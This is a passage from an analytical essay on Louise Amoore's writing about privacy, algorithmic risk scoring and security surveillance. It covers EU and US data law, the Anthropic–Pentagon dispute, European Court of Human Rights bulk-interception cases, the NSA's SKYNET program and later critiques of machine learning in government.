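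On this reading, it is a general inference that wanted travellers are unusually common among people with one-way tickets bought late by a third party, and that inference alone is nobody's personal data. The red mark beside the woman's booking meets all three conditions. European data protection law in late 2026 can therefore ordinarily reach the mark, but it reaches the rule behind it mainly when the rule is applied to someone or when special legislation, such as the passenger data directive, regulates it. The boundary may move as technology improves. If a language model can name two-thirds of a set of forum users from their redacted posts, as one did in the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, identification becomes realistic for more organisations and more pseudonymised data become personal.

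### Data the government can buy

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR that would apply to such cases. Its main constitutional protection is the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company, partly because they can learn so much about a person's life from the accumulated record. But US agencies have taken the view that they need no warrant to buy similar data that is on sale to anyone.

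This gap became part of a public dispute in February 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the department insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models, and he refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

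Amoore could have made the first half of Amodei's argument, that no single record is incriminating and the harm comes from combining them. In the second half, Amodei fears a full portrait of an identifiable person, whereas Amoore thinks agencies do not mainly want one. Privacy law can accommodate his version more easily, because the person portrayed is the kind of claimant the law is designed for.

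No court has yet ruled on that question in the dispute. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A separate case was still pending in Washington. The ruling protects a company's freedom to criticise the government but gives no rights to the people in the purchased records. The restraint on the department came from a supplier's contract terms, which other suppliers need not adopt.

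### Which safeguards fail

Amoore's argument shows that depersonalisation and score-sharing databases do not protect people against inference, because both can work as designed while the agency still writes rules and flags people. It shows that consent does not protect them either, though travellers at a border had little chance to refuse anyway.

Deletion fails when it depends on one person's request, but a regulator can also order a company to delete what it built from personal data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, delete both the photos of users who had closed their accounts and the face recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A similar order against a security agency would remove the algorithms that Amoore says deletion leaves behind, though only a body with access to the agency's systems could check that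 it had complied.

Amoore's argument against purpose limitation is her weakest. She is right that open-ended knowledge discovery conflicts with purpose limitation, but that can be a reason to forbid the discovery, and in 2022 the Court of Justice largely did so for passenger records. Her argument also doesn't undermine human review of flags or outside inspection of the criteria, because neither requires the data behind a screening rule to belong to anyone in particular.

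## Privacy as a political claim, from the essay to Amoore's later work

Amoore would still object if the law worked as the Court of Justice intends, with an official checking every match at the border and judges able to inspect every rule. In *Security and the claim to privacy* she names two harms that she thinks matter more than intrusion into private life, one to associational life and one to politics, and both remain even when an agency handles data properly.

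### Harm to association

She takes the first from Marieke de Goede's *Speculative Security* (2012), a book about the pursuit of terrorist money. A payment means little until software compares it with other payments. Suppose a man gives every month to a charity that runs clinics abroad, and the police later investigate two of its other donors. The software links him to them, though he has never met them, and his bank begins to ask questions. He stops giving, and a neighbour who hears about it never donates to the charity.

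Lawyers would recognise the man's loss, because judges were using privacy to protect association half a century before Amoore's essay. In 1958 the US Supreme Court held that Alabama could not make the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, hand over its membership lists, because exposure would scare people off joining. Amoore's essay does not discuss the right to freedom of association. But it is hard to see how that right would help travellers whose tickets someone else bought, since, unlike the NAACP's members, they have not chosen to join anything.

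The neighbour's loss is closer to the harm Amoore has in mind, which is harm to "futures that are as yet unknowable". It is also harder to prove, because nobody records the donations people decided against. Researchers could compare giving before and after an investigation became public. Amoore cites no evidence of that kind, so the harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

### Harm to politics

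Thomas Keenan, whose *Fables of Responsibility* (1997) Amoore draws on, thinks that someone who applies a rule has not really decided anything, and that responsibility begins where no rule determines what to do. This is close to Amoore's complaint about software that promises to settle political questions, because a guard who follows the screen has no decision of her own to defend.

Amoore's fieldwork on e-Borders complicates this, because the offline team's disputes over its rules and the prime minister's request about flights from Pakistan were also political. But no traveller took part, and the border guard saw only the resulting flag. If the harm is this exclusion, democracies have familiar remedies for it, such as publishing the criteria and letting people object.

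Amoore also argues, more strongly, that people lose the "capacity to make a political claim" because the software has settled what they are likely to become before they say anything. She spent much of the next decade developing this idea.

### A right and a claim

Someone who goes to court over privacy has to present herself as the holder of a recognised right and show that somebody infringed her right. That requires a unified self, which Douzinas says real claimants do not have. Amoore adds that a claim, unlike a right, has no fixed content that engineers can build into a system. To build in a right to privacy, they mask the names, and the agency then reports that it has respected privacy.

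She therefore distinguishes the body of privacy rights from the act of claiming privacy. Any list of rights will leave out somebody whose situation the drafters did not foresee, but that person can still make the claim. If the woman with the red mark beside her booking demands an explanation, and the guard, the agency and a judge all fail to give one, everyone listening learns where accountability ends.

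But a claim needs someone to hear it, and Amoore doesn't say who that would be. A court must at least answer a case that meets its rules, whereas a minister or a software company can ignore a claim.

Success is also hard to define. Women who demanded the vote before the law allowed it were making a claim outside existing rights, which fits Amoore's account well. But they wanted the law to change, and they won when it did. Amoore expects every new right to fall short too, so the only success she describes is exposing the limits of the system, which is valuable mainly if somebody can act on what is exposed.

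The claim also gets some of its force from the rights Amoore criticises. People understand a demand for privacy, and officials feel some need to answer it, largely because courts and constitutions have treated privacy as a right.

### What the Strasbourg judges accepted

After Snowden's disclosures, campaigners in Britain made some demands that fell within existing rights and others that went beyond them. In *Making Digital Surveillance Unacceptable*, Aradau and McCluskey (2021) traced what happened to both by following three cases that journalists and civil liberties groups filed against the United Kingdom at the European Court of Human Rights in 2013 and 2014. A chamber of the court ruled in 2018, and the Grand Chamber ruled in May 2021. Aradau and McCluskey read the submissions, hearings and judgments, and interviewed people who took part.

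They borrow the sociologist Luc Boltanski's idea of the "rise in generality", which holds that the public takes a complaint seriously when the speaker can present it as everyone's concern and not a private grievance. The government did this easily. Its barrister listed child abuse, bombings, organised crime, fraud and cyber-attacks in quick succession, and presented bulk interception as the answer to a threat against the whole community. He also argued that surveillance happened only when analysts selected material, and so affected few people.

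The campaigners replied that the selected material could still cover millions of innocent people, and their barrister warned of a "truly totalitarian" state. But the law lets states interfere with privacy for good reasons, so in court the campaigners had to argue mostly about proportionality and safeguards. One person involved told the researchers that campaigners kept "hiding behind the idea" that more safeguards were needed, instead of asking whether mass surveillance was acceptable at all.

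The judges accepted that the safeguards were too weak and that journalists' confidential material needed more protection. They refused to require reasonable suspicion of a particular person because, they held, bulk interception by definition has no target. They also did not accept that analysing communications in bulk was especially intrusive because it revealed intimate patterns of life, although the EU's Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 2016. A UN expert on free expression argued that people now store their opinions in browsing histories and emails, and that international law allows no interference with opinion. His argument took up two paragraphs, came late and did not change the outcome.

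This supports Amoore's diagnosis more than her remedy. The successful claims fitted a right the court already recognised, and one of them came from a small profession with an established place in the law. Aradau and McCluskey point out that racialised minorities, whom bulk surveillance may endanger most, got no such protection. But the demand that went beyond rights, that mass surveillance is wrong in itself, did not stop it either. Parliament put the powers on a firmer legal footing in 2016, during a public campaign against them. In fairness to Amoore, a court is a poor place to make such a demand, since judges can't easily grant what no right covers.

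Aradau and McCluskey were not testing Amoore's essay, which they don't cite even though they later published in the same journal. The only work of hers they list is the 2008 volume on risk that she edited with de Goede.

### From fragments to attributes

Amoore and Raley (2016) read Snowden's disclosures as evidence that agencies could sift so much data because of machine learning techniques such as pattern recognition. Amoore (2020) then made machine learning her main subject in *Cloud Ethics*, with examples from cancer surgery and policing as well as security.

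In Amoore's later work, the data fragments of the 2014 essay became attributes. A fragment, such as a booking, comes from a particular person, but a model can infer an attribute, such as "likely to overstay a visa", from thousands of strangers' records and assign it to someone who never supplied it. Amoore described the effect in UNSW Centre for Ideas' public conversation *Cloud Ethics*. She had complained to a supermarket manager about facial recognition at the till. She told him it didn't matter that the shop would delete her face, because the system would already have used it to adjust its match scores, with consequences for somebody else. This is her earlier argument against the right to be forgotten, and it has the same weakness. It holds only if the system learns from each face, which a system that merely compares customers with a watchlist doesn't have to do.

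Amoore uses the term "the unattributable" for what a model cannot assign to a person in this way, and she now looks there for political claims. She begins the book with the 2015 protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who was fatally injured in police custody. Police used software that analysed social media, and a neural network extracted even the words on protesters' placards from photographs. A placard reading "police terror" is a direct political claim, but it became another input for predicting trouble.

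The example is awkward for the essay's conclusion. If making a claim in public also gives the system data, then claiming privacy where no court will help may have a drawback that Amoore did not mention in 2014. The example also helps explain why she no longer calls the political claim a claim to privacy, as she did in the essay. In the book, she still asks for claims outside existing rights, but she now counts privacy among those rights. In a passage that the geographer Andrew Dwyer quotes, she asks for claims "not already recognized on the existing terrain of rights to privacy" and of freedoms of association and assembly.

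Amoore's book also has a better security example than GCHQ's 197 reports. SKYNET was an NSA program that scored people in Pakistan on their phone metadata to find al-Qaeda couriers, according to slides that The Intercept published in 2015. It used a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their votes into one score. Each tree is a series of forks, such as whether a phone was often switched off. Amoore is interested in the forks because each could have gone another way, and the final score doesn't show how far the trees disagreed.

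One of the highest SKYNET scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved meeting militants. He sued the US government in 2017. A federal judge dismissed his case the next year because he could not show that his score had put him on a list of targets. The case is a very clear example of what Amoore describes, a claim that finds no redress but exposes the limits of accountability. It also counts against her argument in one respect, because the score led back to a specific man, who sued in his own name.

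### What the reviewers doubted

Discussion of Amoore's views since 2020 has centred on her book *Cloud Ethics*, so it is relevant to the essay only where the two share an idea. In 2021, the geographers Dwyer and O'Grady published a review forum, also titled *Cloud Ethics*, with five commentaries and a reply from Amoore.

Pip Thornton doubts that anyone can resist attribution under digital capitalism, when whole industries make money by combining scattered data to identify and target people. She wants Amoore to pay more attention to the companies that own the systems. Amoore agrees that she does not look mainly to large technology companies for accountability, and says the problem is more serious than their power. When Amazon temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police, Amoore first asked which other forms of recognition would spread behind this appearance of accountability.

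That may be a good question, but it doesn't answer Thornton, who asked whether resistance was possible at all. Her point also counts against the 2014 essay. If companies profit from identifying people, then much of the industry is still after identifiable people, and a right that protects them is less out of date than Amoore suggested.

Till Straube admires Amoore's "unapologetically associative style", in which she builds arguments on words with several meanings, such as "bias" and "stream", and even on the similar sounds of "weight" and "wait". But he asks how much of this is method and how much is writing style. Amoore concedes a risk but defends the practice with an example. She had heard computer scientists use "bias" for something useful, the weighting a model needs to learn. Her surprise led her to reconsider what social scientists mean by the word, and the dangers of assuming that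 an algorithm could be unbiased.

The example is fair, but Straube's question matters more for "attribution", another of the words he lists. An attribute is a property in a dataset, while to attribute something is to assign it to somebody. "The unattributable" could therefore mean whatever the data leave out, which an agency can fix by collecting more, or something about people that no amount of data would capture. Only the second meaning gives a political claim a secure basis, and Amoore's wordplay makes the two easy to confuse.

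Emily Gilbert asks whether focusing so much on how partial and opaque algorithms are lets the people who use them escape responsibility. She adds that an algorithm's complexity does not deter armies, and may even be a reason they invest. Amoore replies that algorithms can still give partial accounts of how they came about, and that this gives people more places to intervene. She calls the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam important but insufficient. On rights in general, she quotes Jacques Derrida's remark that "we are in need of them and they are in need". So by 2021 she openly accepted that political claims depend on the rights they criticise.

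Erin McElroy, who reviewed the book for Society and Space, finds it remote from people already organising against algorithms. She mentions the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. The tenants knew who had to hear them and what would count as winning, both of which are missing from the essay's account of a claim.

### Foreclosure and the exam protests

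Amoore later calls the harm to politics "double political foreclosure". First, a model reduces many possible futures to a single output, which then looks like the solution to a political problem. Second, the model closes off claims in advance, because it can recognise only the attributes it has been built to detect. Both ideas are in the 2014 essay, where she objects to resolving politics by computation and worries about the capacity to make a claim. She now applies them more widely, to almost any use of machine learning by the state.

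Amoore's favourite example of resistance came from British schools. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, an algorithm used each school's past results to limit the grades its pupils could get. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools. Teenagers protested in the streets, and the government dropped the algorithm within days. In the conversation for UNSW Centre for Ideas, she said that the pupils objected to a system that predicted what they would achieve from what others had achieved before them, and that they had not asked anyone to make it fairer.

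Amoore may be too quick to set fairness aside, given how unfair the grades were. Still, the protest is the best evidence that a claim of her kind can work. It worked because every pupil knew their result, thousands of families received theirs on the same day, and ministers could fall back on teachers' grades. A traveller with a secret risk score has none of these advantages. Amoore notes that the algorithm was also old-fashioned, with written rules, so teachers and computer scientists could work out what it was doing.

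### From written rules to learned features

The e-Borders team wrote its rules by hand. With a deep neural network, engineers supply examples and a target, and the software adjusts its internal weights until its outputs come close to the target. It does this by picking out features, which are useful patterns in the data that nobody has written down. By 2023 Amoore was arguing that this had changed politics as well as computing, because officials could start from the answer they wanted, such as a cap on immigration, and work backwards.

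She thinks it also changes what a legal challenge can achieve. The British Home Office used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applications by risk, with nationality among its inputs. The campaigning law firm Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it as discriminatory. Amoore calls such challenges "necessary" but "insufficient". Nationality can be taken out of a written rule, but a trained model may still reach much the same result from an applicant's travel history, marriage or time spent abroad.

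Amoore's point about substitutes is sound, although hand-written rules can use them too. The e-Borders rules about Pakistan, for example, used routes and lengths of stay. She also understates what the case won. The Home Office suspended the whole tool in August 2020, before any judgment, and promised to redesign the process.

Amoore is less convincing on the pandemic. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, later released a photograph of a planning whiteboard with the question "who do we not save?" on it. Amoore treats the question as a parameter in a model. But people wrote it, in plain words, and the photograph doesn't show that a model answered it for them.

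Amoore's view of rules softened in this period. In 2014 she saw them as the means by which the data derivative caused harm. By 2023 she granted that democratic life and human rights had also developed in a world of rules, though she felt no nostalgia for it. She still wanted people to name harms that go beyond privacy, data protection and existing rights.

### Generative models

*A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to generative AI. An image classifier learns to match each image to a label, while a generative model estimates the distribution its training data came from and produces new examples that would fit it. These examples can include things that appear nowhere in the data, whereas the rule that flagged a traveller in 2011 picked out a combination somebody had already noticed.

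Their main example is a demonstration video by the software company Palantir, in which a military operator asks a language model for three ways to target a piece of enemy equipment. The model suggests an aircraft, long-range artillery or a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues argue that reducing the possibilities to three outputs rules out other decisions, and they ask what data would lead a model to suggest de-escalation. But the operator had asked only for ways to attack, which ruled out de-escalation before the model produced anything. The example is therefore better evidence about how armies use such systems than about the systems' own logic.

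Amoore and colleagues raise privacy when they discuss Palantir's 2023 contract for a data platform in England's National Health Service. The public worried mostly about an American company's access to personal health records. Amoore and colleagues find that worry understandable, but they are more concerned about how the company's models will affect decisions about care. A patient could share both concerns, and she may find it easier to get a hearing for an objection about her records.
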